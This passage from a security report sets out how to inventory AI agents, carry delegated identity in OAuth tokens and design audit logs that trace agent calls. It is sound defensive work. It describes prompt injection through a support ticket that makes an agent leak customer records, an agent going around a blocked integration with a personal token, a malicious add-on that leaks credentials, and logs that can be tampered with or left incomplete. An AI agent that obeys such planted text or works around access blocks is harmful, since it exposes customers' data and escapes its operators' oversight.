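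Software that continuously logs name lookups and new processes could catch the short-lived scripts, and its logs can later help build the agent-call graph. The study suggests this approach but did not test it. It also did not scan a real organisation's computers, so it gives no estimate of how many unapproved agents companies have.

### What an inventory entry needs

Finding an agent gives the SOC little more than a name, a user and a computer or platform. To use the entry in an investigation, analysts also need to know what the agent is for and what it can reach. The document agent from the refund example might have this entry:

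| Field | Document agent | Use to the SOC |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer support | Someone to call who can explain or stop it |
| Purpose | Sends letters about open tickets | A standard for judging its activity |
| Credentials | Its own service account, with expiry date | The name to search for in logs, and what to revoke |
| Reachable APIs | Template store, email service | The harm it could do |
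| Expected destinations | Addresses in the customer database | A check on where it sends data |
| Date of last use | Today | Whether it still needs its access |

A rule defines the expected destinations, because a fixed list would not include the new customers the agent emails every day. In the harmful version of the refund example, the agent breaks this rule by sending the email to an address taken from the ticket.

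A chatbot's entry should also list who can use it. Token Security found that 28.8% of its customers' agentic chatbots were open to the whole organisation. If a sales manager connects one to the customer database with an administrator's key, everyone who can open the chatbot gets that key's access, and the database may record all their requests under one account.

The date of last use shows which access the company can remove. According to the same vendor data, 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used but still had active access. Apelblat told Help Net Security that companies treat agents as disposable experiments and that ownership is often unclear because business users create them. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. Revoking unused chatbots' credentials is worthwhile even if the true share is much lower, because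 it disrupts nobody's work and a thief could use a copied key even if nobody had ever opened the chatbot.

### When blocking an integration leaves the access open

An inventory of an agent's integrations can be accurate and still not show everything the agent can access. In a case from NordLayer, a network security company, an agent blocked on one integration reached the same data with a personal API token.

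Atlassian lets administrators stop users from connecting to its MCP server with API tokens. But Scalekit, which sells authentication software for agents, notes that Confluence's ordinary API accepts these tokens without an administrator's permission. An agent that can run commands and has its user's token can call that API directly and read the documents its user can read.

The "reachable APIs" field should therefore list every API the agent's credentials can access, including through any personal tokens stored where the agent can read them. After blocking an integration, an administrator can test the block by asking the agent to fetch a harmless document by any means available. If the agent succeeds, the administrator needs to revoke the token or reduce its permissions. Otherwise the block may only have made the agent harder to see, because its requests now go to the ordinary API under an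 employee's name instead of through a server meant for agents.

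## Recording who acted for whom in each credential

An inventory gives the SOC an account name to search for, but the search finds only what each API logged, which depends largely on the credential sent with the call. An agent can use the token of the person it acts for, a shared service account, its own identity, or a delegated token that identifies both the person and the agent.

### The same call with four credentials

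In call c2 of the refund example, the support agent reads one customer record for Maria. Depending on the credential, the customer database would log one of these lines:

```
Maria's own token       14:02:11  read_customer  records=1  user=maria
Shared service account  14:02:11  read_customer  records=1  user=svc-support
Agent's own identity    14:02:11  read_customer  records=1  user=support-agent
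Delegated token         14:02:11  read_customer  records=1  user=maria  actor=support-agent
```

An analyst who has only that line can answer these questions:

| Credential | Whose request was it? | Did an agent make the call? | Which agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's own token | Maria's, apparently | Unknown | Unknown |
| Shared service account | Unknown | Unknown, if scripts also use the account | Unknown |
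| Agent's own identity | Unknown | Yes | The support agent |
| Delegated token | Maria's | Yes | The support agent |

The log line for Maria's own token is the most misleading, since it reads as if she had opened the record herself. An easy partial fix is for the database to log the client identifier that an OAuth token can carry, which shows which registered application requested the token. The analyst can then separate the agent's calls from those of Maria's browser. The identifier is less useful when several agents share one registration, and a personal API token that Maria created by hand may not have one.

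The shared service account, the most common arrangement in the Cloud Security Alliance survey, leaves all three questions open.

The agent's own identity is enough for work that nobody requested, such as a nightly check for overdue refunds. For Maria's ticket, using only that identity leaves her name out of the log. It can also make the agent a confused deputy, because the database checks only the agent's permissions, which cover every customer. With a delegated token, the database can also check whether Maria may read the record. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that one agent may alternate between independent work and work for a user. Such an agent needs both kinds of credential, and the SOC needs to know which one the agent used for each call.

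### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), also called RFC 8693, is an internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) for exchanging one token for another. It describes two ways for one party to act for another. Under impersonation, the agent receives Maria's rights within some limits, and the API that receives the token cannot distinguish the agent from Maria. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the API can identify it as her representative.

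Impersonation in this sense is authorised. The token can have a narrow scope and a short life, so it does not have to give the agent more access than a delegated token would. The two tokens differ in what the API can record. The standard lets each organisation choose between them, but South argues that delegation should replace impersonation for agents, because nobody is clearly accountable when an agent's actions cannot be distinguished from a user's.

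### How token exchange works

For call c2, an exchange that produces a delegated token has five steps:

1. Maria signs in to the support application, which receives a token that names her. This is the **subject token**, and it identifies the person for whom the agent will act.
2. The support agent obtains a token that names the agent itself, the **actor token**.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the company's authorisation server and requests a new one, for use at the customer database only and for reading customers only.
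4. The server validates both tokens and decides whether the support agent may act for Maria. Her token can list the parties that may do so, in a field called "may_act".
5. The server issues a signed token that names Maria and the agent, and the agent presents it to the customer database with call c2.

The fields in a token are called claims. Decoded, the token at c2 would contain these:

```json
{
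  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "exp": 1791209230,
  "scope": "customers.read",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The first four claims identify the server that issued the token, the API that should accept it, the expiry time (in seconds since the start of 1970) and the permitted actions. The "sub" claim names the subject, Maria, and the "act" claim names the current actor, the support agent.

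The actor token is optional. In an appendix, Jones and colleagues note that delegation is impossible without one, so a request with only Maria's token produces a token that names only Maria. Even if the agent sends both tokens, whether the new one names both Maria and the agent depends on the server's policy. A development team can therefore truthfully report that it uses token exchange while every log line shows only Maria. To confirm that the agent is named, the SOC has to inspect a decoded token.

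At c3, the support agent hands over to the document agent. The support agent first obtains a token addressed to the document agent, which still names Maria as the subject and the support agent as the actor. The document agent then uses that token as its subject token, adds its own actor token, and requests a token for the email service. The server can place the earlier actor inside the new one, so the token at c5 looks like this:

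```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "email-service",
  "exp": 1791209260,
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": {
    "sub": "document-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

The delegation chain in the token starts with the subject, then runs from the innermost actor, which is the earliest, to the outermost, which is the current one.

This depends on the two agents having separate identities. If both run inside one piece of orchestration software under a single registration, there may be no exchange at c3, and the token at c5 would name only the support agent. An agent may also appear twice in the nesting if it exchanges its own token again, for example to narrow the token's scope, so analysts should not assume that each entry is a different agent.

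The exchange also does not tie the new token to the old one, so revoking Maria's original token does not cancel the tokens that agents have already obtained with it unless the company has set up its systems to do so.

### Earlier actors in the chain

The standard requires an API to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to permit a call. Earlier actors, which are nested in the token, are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions". The email service may refuse c5 because of who Maria is or what the document agent is, but not because the support agent came earlier in the chain.

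The rule covers only access decisions, so a SOC can still use the whole chain for detection. Suppose the support agent reads tickets from the public. A call to the payroll system with that agent anywhere in its chain would deserve an alert, even though the payroll system is not allowed to refuse the call for that reason.

The standard permits nesting, but Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that it has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating a chain over several exchanges. One company's server might keep every earlier actor while another's drops all but the latest, and both would comply. In *AI Identity*, a review of about 80 sources, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) similarly conclude that OAuth handles a single delegation well but lacks a way to chain several.

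To fill the gap, Prasad and colleagues propose six profiles, or sets of rules. Some disclose only part of the chain, or only the current actor, to the recipient. A company might well want that when the recipient is another company, but the recipient's log then cannot contain the full chain, and an investigator would have to get the rest from the server that issued the token.

The "act" claim also does not show whether the actor is an AI agent. In the standard's example the actor is an administrator, but it could equally be a conventional program. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness proposes a machine-readable label for the type of actor. His draft also keeps three identifiers separate: the registered application, the person who authorised the work, and the actor using the authority. Until servers issue such labels, the SOC has to look up each actor's name in its inventory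 to learn whether it is an agent.

### What a token cannot show

A token cannot show whether Maria wanted a particular call. In the harmful version of the refund example, the tokens at c2 and c5 would be the same as in the harmless version. The server issued the c2 token for reading customers, which Maria's job allows, before the agent chose which customers to read. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat a valid token as not enough evidence that the agent is authorised to make a specific request.

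The gap is wider for agents than for ordinary applications. When Maria clicks a "send refund letter" button, South would count the click as a clear and auditable grant of intent. When she types "sort out this ticket", the agent has to work out how much authority she meant to give, and the token contains neither her sentence nor the agent's interpretation of it.

A token also might not identify the task. If Maria gives the agent two tickets within five minutes, the agent can use the same token for both, and the log lines will then have the same user and actor.

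Sometimes more than one person requests the same work. If Maria and a colleague both ask for updates on the same customer, the agent may answer them with one database query. Surapani and colleagues note that delegation can branch and merge in this way, but the token can hold only one subject and a single line of actors. South reports that no popular protocol supports agents that work for a group of people with different permissions. In practice, the log will name either one requester or the agent itself.

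Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If a thief copies the token at c2 and uses it before it expires, the database will record Maria and the support agent, not the thief. A server can prevent this by binding the token to a secret key that the agent keeps, so a copied token is useless without the key. McGuinness's proposal includes such a binding.

### Transaction tokens and identity across organisations

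*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) addresses one of these problems, the missing link to a task. When a request enters a company's systems, a gateway exchanges the incoming token for a signed transaction token that lasts for minutes at most. Each service that handles the request validates the transaction token and passes it on unchanged. It includes a unique transaction identifier ("txn"), the person or program for whom the work is done ("sub"), and the program that requested the token ("req_wl"). If Maria's request entered this way, the logs of the ticket system, customer database, template store and email service could all contain the same transaction identifier.

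A transaction token can also carry details of the original request that later services cannot alter. The draft's example is an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. The token for a refund task could carry the ticket number and customer number, provided that the gateway takes the customer number from the ticket system's account field and not from the text of the complaint. The customer database could then refuse, or at least flag, a request for forty other customers. This would catch the harmful version at c2, which the "sub" and "act" claims cannot do. However, it suits only tasks whose limits are clear at the start, such as "close ticket 4417", and not open-ended ones such as "find out why refunds are late".

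Transaction tokens have two other limitations when used with agents. If a token expires while an agent waits overnight for an approval, the token service must refuse to replace it. The agent would have to start a new transaction, presumably with a new identifier, and the SOC would need some other value to connect the two halves of the task. Also, "req_wl" identifies only the program that requested the token, so the document agent might not appear anywhere.

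*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes replacing the token whenever one agent hands over to another. The new token updates a claim about the agents but keeps the "sub" and "act" claims from the start of the transaction. At c5, "act" would therefore still name the first agent, whereas under ordinary token exchange it names the document agent. A SIEM rule that always treats "act" as the current actor would then attribute the email to the wrong agent. McGuinness describes the general problem that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent actors in different kinds of token.

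Transaction tokens are valid only within one trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls. If the email service belongs to an outside vendor, c5 leaves that domain. The IETF draft *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) defines a way to carry the identities across. The company's authorisation server issues a signed grant, which the vendor's server accepts before issuing its own token. If the vendor then calls a third organisation, it repeats the protocol at that boundary. This works only if the vendor trusts the company's server. The company also has to arrange access to the vendor's log, which will hold the record of c5.

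### Workload identity and guidance on agents

All of these tokens depend on the authorisation server being able to identify the program that requests them. A workload identity system makes this possible by checking properties of a workload, which is a running copy of a program, before issuing it a short-lived certificate. SPIFFE, an open framework, already does this, and the IETF's WIMSE working group is writing standards for how workloads use their identities with one another. The support agent could authenticate with such a certificate in step 2 of the exchange, instead of a password that somebody might copy.

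Otsuka and colleagues rate workload identity as the most mature part of agent identity and the only one they consider ready for production. It can distinguish thousands of copies of the same agent running at once, which a name such as "support-agent" cannot. But they write that it "authenticates the container and not the content", so the support agent's certificate would be equally valid before and after the agent read the harmful ticket.

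In his white paper, South finds existing OAuth methods adequate for an agent that works within a single trust domain while its user waits, but less suitable for agents that work unattended, cross domains or create other agents. Maria's refund is the easier case as long as the company runs all four systems. South also urges vendors not to develop separate identity systems for agents, since each would have different weaknesses and need its own integration.

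In a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a notice for a conference talk in November. *Software and SI [sic] Agent Identity and Authorization*, a web page from NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, now summarises the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. Otsuka and colleagues observed in April that the concept paper contained no implementation guidance.

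| Work | Latest version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | January 2020 | Published standard |
| Identity chaining across domains | Draft 17, 19 July 2026 | In the queue for publication as a standard on 21 August |
| Transaction tokens | Draft 11, 30 July 2026 | Working group has agreed; due to go for approval by December 2026 |
| Workload identity architecture (WIMSE) | Draft 8, 6 July 2026 | Working group draft |
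| Actor profile for delegation | April 2026 | One person's proposal |
| Transaction tokens for agents | May 2026 | One person's proposal |
| Verifiable actor chains | June 2026 | Proposal by a few individuals |
| OpenID Foundation paper | October 2025 | White paper, not a standard |
| NIST's agent identity project | 5 February 2026 | Concept paper; comment period closed on 2 April |

A company building agents today can rely on the published standard and can probably plan for identity chaining in close to its present form. The three individual proposals are less reliable because the IETF may change them heavily or never adopt them. They matter mainly as evidence that people who work on these protocols consider nested actors underspecified.

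### Identity fields in cloud providers' logs

A company can decide what its own APIs log, but on the large cloud platforms it has to use the provider's log fields. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each represent one party acting for another in their own way, and none simply copies a nested "act" claim into the log.

AWS CloudTrail, which logs calls to Amazon's cloud services, records the caller in a "userIdentity" block. An agent on AWS typically works under a role, a set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily, so the block contains the role and a session name. By default, neither identifies Maria. The program that takes on the role can set a "source identity", such as her user name, which stays the same if the session takes on further roles. CloudTrail also has an "onBehalfOf" field for people who sign in through Amazon's IAM Identity Center, but it appears only when the agent's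 application and the service it calls both pass the person's identity along.

Google Cloud's audit logs record the caller's account in the "principalEmail" field. When one account impersonates a service account, that field contains the service account, and "serviceAccountDelegationInfo" lists the accounts that impersonated it, in order, similar to a chain of nested actors. However, the list includes only accounts that took part in the impersonation. If Maria types a request into an agent that runs under a service account, she is not listed, because her account did not impersonate the service account.

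Microsoft Entra's sign-in logs record which user and application a token was issued for. Calls made with the token appear in the logs of the API that received them. For example, Microsoft Graph's activity logs include a user identifier and an application identifier for a request made on a user's behalf. In Microsoft's "on-behalf-of" flow, a service trades the user's token for one addressed to the next service. The new token identifies the user and the service that made the trade, but not earlier services, so an analyst has to reconstruct the chain from successive sign-in records. Microsoft has also introduced a separate type of identity for agents, which lets sign-in records distinguish them from other applications.

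In all three, the provider can record both the person and the software in some configurations, but often records only one. The available fields also vary between services of the same provider. Before relying on these fields, the SOC should have the agent make one harmless call to each service it uses and check the resulting record.

### Where the identity gets lost

Even when the authorisation server issues perfect tokens, the names in them may not reach the SIEM. Suppose that each agent in the refund example requests a correct delegated token for every call, and that three of the four business systems handle identity badly:

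| Call | How the system handles identity | Identity in the log |
|---|---|---|
| c1, ticket system | Validates and logs both names | user=maria actor=support-agent |
| c2, customer database | An MCP server in between uses its own account | user=records-connector |
| c4, template store | Accepts only an API key | key=templates-01 |
| c5, email service | Validates both names but logs only one | user=maria |

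At c2, the support agent calls an MCP server, which validates the token and then calls the database under its own service account. The MCP server can identify Maria and the support agent, but the database cannot. South reports that MCP had not fully standardised how such servers authenticate to the systems behind them, and that many used custom methods. The token exchange standard would let the MCP server trade the token it receives for one addressed to the database. The new token would name the server as the current actor and could name the support agent as an earlier one. If developers cannot change the server, it should at least log the names of Maria and the support agent with a request number that also appears in the database's log.

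At c4, the template store is too old to accept tokens. The company can put a gateway in front of it that validates the delegated token, logs both names and then makes the call with the key. The gateway must be the only holder of the key, because an agent or person with a copy could bypass the gateway and the store's log would look the same. Giving each agent its own key is also possible but less effective, because the key identifies the agent and not Maria.

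The failure at c5 is easy to overlook because access control works correctly. The email service checks that both Maria and the document agent may send mail, but it logs only her name, so she appears to have sent the email herself. An analyst would look further into the lines for c2 and c4 because they are obviously incomplete, but the line for c5 looks complete.

Some developers omit identity fields because they rightly avoid writing tokens into logs, where a thief could copy and reuse them. Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid logging a complete transaction token for that reason, but they allow a service to log a hash of the token, or its contents without the signature. The email service can record the values of "sub" and "act" without storing anything that would let a thief send mail. Names are personal data in many jurisdictions, so a company may prefer to log a pseudonym that authorised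 investigators can look up.

If the email service cannot be changed soon, analysts can get some of the missing information from the authorisation server's log. It can show that at 14:02:40 the document agent obtained a token, valid for five minutes, to send email for Maria. An email logged under her name during those minutes probably came from the agent. If Maria was also sending emails then, the analyst would need further evidence to tell which were hers.

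## Choosing where to log and what each record must hold

Each system involved in an agent's task records a different part of it, as the email service and the authorisation server do in the refund example. The SOC has to decide which systems to collect records from and what each record must contain.

### Where to collect records

The table shows what each of seven collection points could record of the harmful refund, in which the support agent reads forty customer records (c2) and the document agent emails them to an address from the ticket (c5). The last column covers the case where an attacker has taken control of the agent's software.

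| Collection point | What it can record | What it misses | Could the attacker alter or omit records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime (the orchestration software) | All five calls, including the hand-over c3, with arguments and results | What happens inside the systems it calls | Yes, both |
| Model provider | The ticket's text in the prompt, and the calls the model requested | Whether the software made those calls | Omit, by making calls without the model |
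| Tool or API gateway | Arguments and results of the calls that pass through it | The hand-over, and calls that take another route | Omit, if another route exists |
| Identity provider | Which agent obtained a token, for whom and for which API | What the agent did with the token | Omit, by reusing a token or key |
| Called API | Forty records read at c2; the recipient at c5 | The reason for the call, and calls to other systems | No, but the attacker can send it a false task identifier |
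| Endpoint software | The agent's process, the programs it starts and its connections | The contents of encrypted calls | Yes, with administrator rights |
| Network | Addresses, times and amounts of data | The contents of encrypted calls | No, but a relay can hide the destination |

The harmful refund is milder than the case in the last column. The ticket misleads the model, but the orchestration software still works as written, so its records remain accurate. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose an audit system that relies on this distinction. The software around the model writes every record, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted, and the records go to a store the agent cannot modify. The separate store matters most for agents with command-line access, which could otherwise edit a log file on their own machine.

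A model provider's log can be accurate and still mislead. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, describes a test at Datadog, a monitoring vendor, with a malicious add-on for a coding agent. The add-on ran a command that sent a login credential to an attacker before the model received any text. The model then refused to use the add-on, so a log of prompts and answers would suggest that the attack had failed, although the credential had already been sent.

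A gateway can log only the traffic that passes through it. Datadog found that some of its own agents were bypassing its gateway and sending requests straight to model providers. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, says gateways also miss planning, document retrieval and tools that run inside an application, although his employer, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway.

Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026) favours endpoint software for logging agents on employees' computers. The consultancy regards AI vendors' logs as self-reported because they come from the product under investigation, whereas endpoint software records activity independently. However, when an agent uses Microsoft Word to change a document, the endpoint log shows Word as the program that made the change. The consultancy therefore scores activity from 0 to 100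 by how strongly the evidence links it to the agent. Actions by the agent's own program score 90 or more, and those by another program on a file the agent recently read score between 50 and 79. The consultancy gives no error rates for these scores, and the method does not work for agents on a vendor's servers.

For a business agent like Maria's, the most useful pair of places to log is the agent's runtime and the APIs the agent calls. The runtime can record which calls belong together and what the agent had read before each one. The API logs provide a check on the runtime logs because a different system writes them. If the customer database logs a read with no matching call in the runtime logs, either the runtime omitted a record or somebody else used the credential. A gateway is the next best choice when a vendor does not release its runtime logs.

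### The Microsoft 365 Copilot audit gap

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's documents, left customers with incomplete audit logs in 2025. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, discovered it on 4 July while testing a product that relied on the log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording that it had accessed the file. A user could cause this deliberately by wording the request in a certain way, but it also happened by accident. An employee about to join a competitor could have used Copilot to read files without leaving the usual record.

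Korman reported the flaw immediately, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August Microsoft told him it would release the full fix on 17 August and he could publish his findings the next day. It rated the flaw "important" and declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability, because the flaw was not "critical" and customers did not have to install anything. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers. These replies come from Korman's account.

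heise's *AI assistant* adds that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had described the logging errors at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, about a year before the fix. A company that used Copilot in that period may have gaps in its log that it doesn't know about.

When logging worked, Copilot's access to a file was logged as a Copilot interaction rather than an ordinary file access. Korman considers this correct because the user had not opened the file directly. But when that record was missing, nothing else in the log showed that the file had been read. If the file store had written its own entry for each read, naming both Copilot and the user, there would have been a record of the access even if Copilot logged nothing.

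The called system should therefore always write its own record. In the refund example, the customer database should log the forty reads at c2 even if the agent's runtime also logs them. Some assistants read copies of documents from a search index. The file store then receives no request, so the index has to write the record.

### The minimum record

The table below lists the fields that an investigator needs for each call, filled in for two calls in the harmful refund.

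| Field | c2 | c5 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:11 | 14:02:41 | What happened first? |
| Task identifier | task-881 | task-881 | Which calls belong together? |
| Parent call | none (Maria's request) | c3 | What started this call? |
| Person | maria | maria | Who asked for the work? |
| Agent and version | support-agent, v12 | document-agent, v7 | Which software acted, and had it just changed? |
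| Credential identifier | token 91 | token 94 | What must the SOC revoke? |
| Tool and API | read_customer, customer database | send_email, email service | What could the call do? |
| Arguments or their hash | 40 customer numbers | recipient and text | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Source of each argument | c1, complaint text | recipient: c1, complaint text; text: c2 and c4 | Who influenced the call? |
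| Policy decision | allowed, rule 6 | allowed, rule 9 | Did a control examine the call? |
| Result | success | accepted | Did it work? |
| Amount of data returned | 40 records | 1 message number | How much could have leaked? |

The version should cover the model and the agent's instructions as well as its code, since a change to any of them can alter the agent's behaviour. The credential identifier should be a serial number or a hash of the token, not the token itself. The person, the agent and the credential have separate fields because their names can differ, and Levine and colleagues found that investigators need to know who started the work, which agent requested the action and which account the receiving service authenticated.

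No single collection point can supply every field reliably. The runtime can record the parent call and the source of each argument, which the customer database cannot detect. The database can more reliably record how many records it returned. Each should log the fields it can establish directly, along with the task identifier, so that the SOC can match the two log entries.

In the refund example, the most valuable field is the source of each argument, because it shows that the recipient's address came from the ticket. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on a coding agent. Hidden instructions in a bug report lead the agent to send out cloud credentials and delete the project's history, and the log shows only tool calls that look legitimate.

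It is also the hardest field to fill. The runtime could list everything in the prompt when the model requested the call, but if the hand-over passed the ticket along, the list would include the ticket in both versions of c5. Searching the earlier results for the value itself is more precise. In the harmful version, the runtime would find the recipient's address in the ticket's complaint text and not in the customer record. The record should name the field the value came from as well as the call, because at c2 a customer number from the ticket's account field is normal, but forty numbers from the complaint text are suspicious.

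The search fails when the model rewrites a value, for example by summarising forty records in a paragraph. The runtime can then fall back on the longer list of possible sources, and the record should indicate which method the runtime used. The runtime also has to label each result with its source when the result arrives, because an attacker can write a false source into the text. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment with a check that trusted such text, in which one planted line made the check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

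The policy decision should record whether a control allowed the call, refused it or sent it to a person for approval. Refused calls need records too, since they show what the agent attempted. In the study that included the planted-line experiment, researchers replayed existing agent logs through a monitor. The monitor caught most of the attack chains, but it flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the logs rarely contained approvals and never contained times. Each approval also needs its own identifier, because an agent that restarts after a crash may carry out one approved action twice.

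### How OpenTelemetry compares

Many developers already record their software's activity with OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard used mainly to find faults and slow steps. Its basic record is a span, which covers one operation and has a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for agents, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for tool calls.

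Both are marked "Development", so their fields may still change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including the addition of MCP fields in 1.39. Wang reports that the project moved the AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, with version 1.42.0 of the main conventions, and that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. These changes can break detections. Version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", so a rule that searches only for the old name will silently stop matching when a development team updates its software. The SOC should record which version of the conventions each agent uses and test its rules after every update.

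The table compares the minimum record with the April 2026 OpenTelemetry conventions and with the record that Shah and Kathrotia propose.

| Field | OpenTelemetry | Shah and Kathrotia |
|---|---|---|
| Time | yes | yes |
| Task identifier | trace and conversation identifiers | session identifier |
| Parent call | parent span | links between inputs and outputs |
| Person | no field | responsible person or organisation |
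| Agent and version | yes | acting component, no version |
| Credential identifier | no field | the permission in use |
| Tool and API | tool name and type | tool |
| Arguments | optional, off by default | arguments, or a hash and pointer |
| Source of each argument | no field | yes, with a trust label |
| Policy decision | no field | checks, results and approvals |
| Result | errors; full result optional | hash and pointer |
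| Amount of data returned | no field | no field |

TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* attributes the gaps to the conventions' intended audience. A developer tracing a fault needs to know which version of an agent ran, whereas an auditor needs to know who authorised it and within what limits. Developers can add the missing fields as custom attributes, which is easier than building a second logging system. They should also check whether OpenTelemetry keeps every trace, because teams that monitor performance often keep only a sample. If a company keeps one trace in ten, its SOC will lack traces for nine in ten harmful refunds.

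Shah and Kathrotia tested how much the additional fields help. They ran 120 harmless simulated tasks and 120 with deliberate faults, such as injected instructions or an approval used twice. For each kind of record, they measured how many faulty runs a checker detected and how often it identified the step that caused the fault.

| Records available | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
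|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry AI spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Proposed records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Proposed records, with checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry spans contained no lasting record of approvals, so the checker raised false alarms about privileged actions that a person had approved. When the researchers removed the links between inputs and outputs from their own records, the share of faulty steps identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3%, which supports recording the source of each argument.

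The overall scores are less informative because the researchers chose six kinds of fault that their records were designed to expose, and real attackers will not limit themselves to those six. Independent evidence is scarce. Only two of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed were about operations, compared with 11 about attacks and 12 about defences.

### Detecting altered and missing records

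Several proposals make log records tamper-evident with a hash chain. A hash is a short code computed from a record, and any change to the record produces a different code. Each new record includes the hash of the one before it:

hash of record n = H(contents of record n, hash of record n − 1)

If someone changes or deletes the record of c2, the hash stored with the next record no longer matches. Shah and Kathrotia describe two systems of this kind. The Agent Flight Recorder adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action. AEGIS also scans calls before they run, which takes about 8.3 milliseconds, and holds risky ones for human approval. The recording and scanning delays are negligible for an agent.

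Deleting the most recent records leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that guards against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an independent store. The system detected all 500 test alterations.

A valid hash chain proves only that nobody changed the records after the software wrote them. The guarantee described by He and Yu doesn't cover compromised producers or events that the application never logged. Checking the chain would not have revealed the Copilot gap, because the missing entries were never in the log. Hash chains help against someone who can access the log store, such as a dishonest administrator, but they don't replace a second record from the called API.

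### Volume and cost

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day with 30 calls each, producing 3 million records a day. A record with the minimum fields might take 2 KB, and one that also holds the full text of arguments and results might take 50 KB. He and Yu report that Amazon's log service charges $0.50 per GB to take in data and $0.005 per GB to search it.

| | Minimum fields (2 KB) | With full content (50 KB) |
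|---|---|---|
| Data per day | 6 GB | 150 GB |
| Data in 180 days | 1.08 TB | 27 TB |
| Cost to take in one day's data | $3 | $75 |
| Cost of one search over 180 days | $5.40 | $135 |
| 100 rules, each searching the past day every hour | $72 a day | $1,800 a day |

These totals exclude storage and the indexing fees that some vendors charge. They would triple if the runtime, the gateway and the called API each wrote a record of this size. The 2 KB estimate is high, since the records that Shah and Kathrotia tested averaged 524 bytes. At that size, 3 million records would take about 1.6 GB.

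A company that runs this many agents can afford to ingest full content, but searching it constantly is expensive. Detections should run on the small records, and the full content should be stored elsewhere for investigators.

Logging the whole prompt at every step would take far more storage than logging only what each step adds, because the orchestration software resends everything from the earlier steps to the model. If each of 30 steps adds 5 KB, the 30 prompts total 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 2,325 KB. Storing each addition once takes 150 KB, about one-fifteenth as much.

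### Full content, hashes and pointers

Logging full content makes investigations much easier. An analyst who has the text of ticket 4417 can read the injected instructions in a minute. If the log holds only hashes, the analyst can tell that the ticket supplied the recipient's address, but not what other instructions it contained.

However, the log would then contain copies of the customer records, and everyone who can search the SIEM could read them. A tool result may also contain a password or an API key, which would make the log worth stealing. OpenTelemetry advises against recording prompts and outputs by default because of these risks and the cost. For production systems, it recommends keeping the content in separate storage with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the span. He and Yu separate free text because an instruction injected into a stored ticket could also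 mislead an AI assistant that the SOC uses to read its logs.

Hashes let the SOC make some comparisons without the content. If the runtime hashes each email address in the ticket, the customer record and the outgoing message, the SOC can see which source contains the recipient's address. The runtime has to hash each address separately, since a hash of the whole ticket would match nothing in the email. It also has to standardise the addresses first, because "Ann@example.com" and "ann@example.com" have different hashes.

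An ordinary hash does not hide a value that is easy to guess. An eight-digit customer number has 100 million possibilities, and a computer that tests a million a second would try them all in 100 seconds. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for identifiers, because nobody can test guesses against them without the secret key. The SOC should also keep a few harmless facts in plain form, such as the recipient's domain and the number of customers, because a rule cannot use a hash to check whether an address is outside the company.

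A reasonable arrangement is to send the minimum record of every call to the SIEM, with keyed hashes for personal identifiers and a pointer to the full content. Software removes passwords and keys from the content, which then goes to an encrypted store that only authorised investigators can open. The company can delete the content sooner than the records, but if it does so after 30 days, an investigation that begins on day 60 will have only the hashes. For agents with long-term memory, however, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the source text of each memory for as long as the memory exists, since an injected instruction may take effect months later.

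### Legal requirements and official guidance

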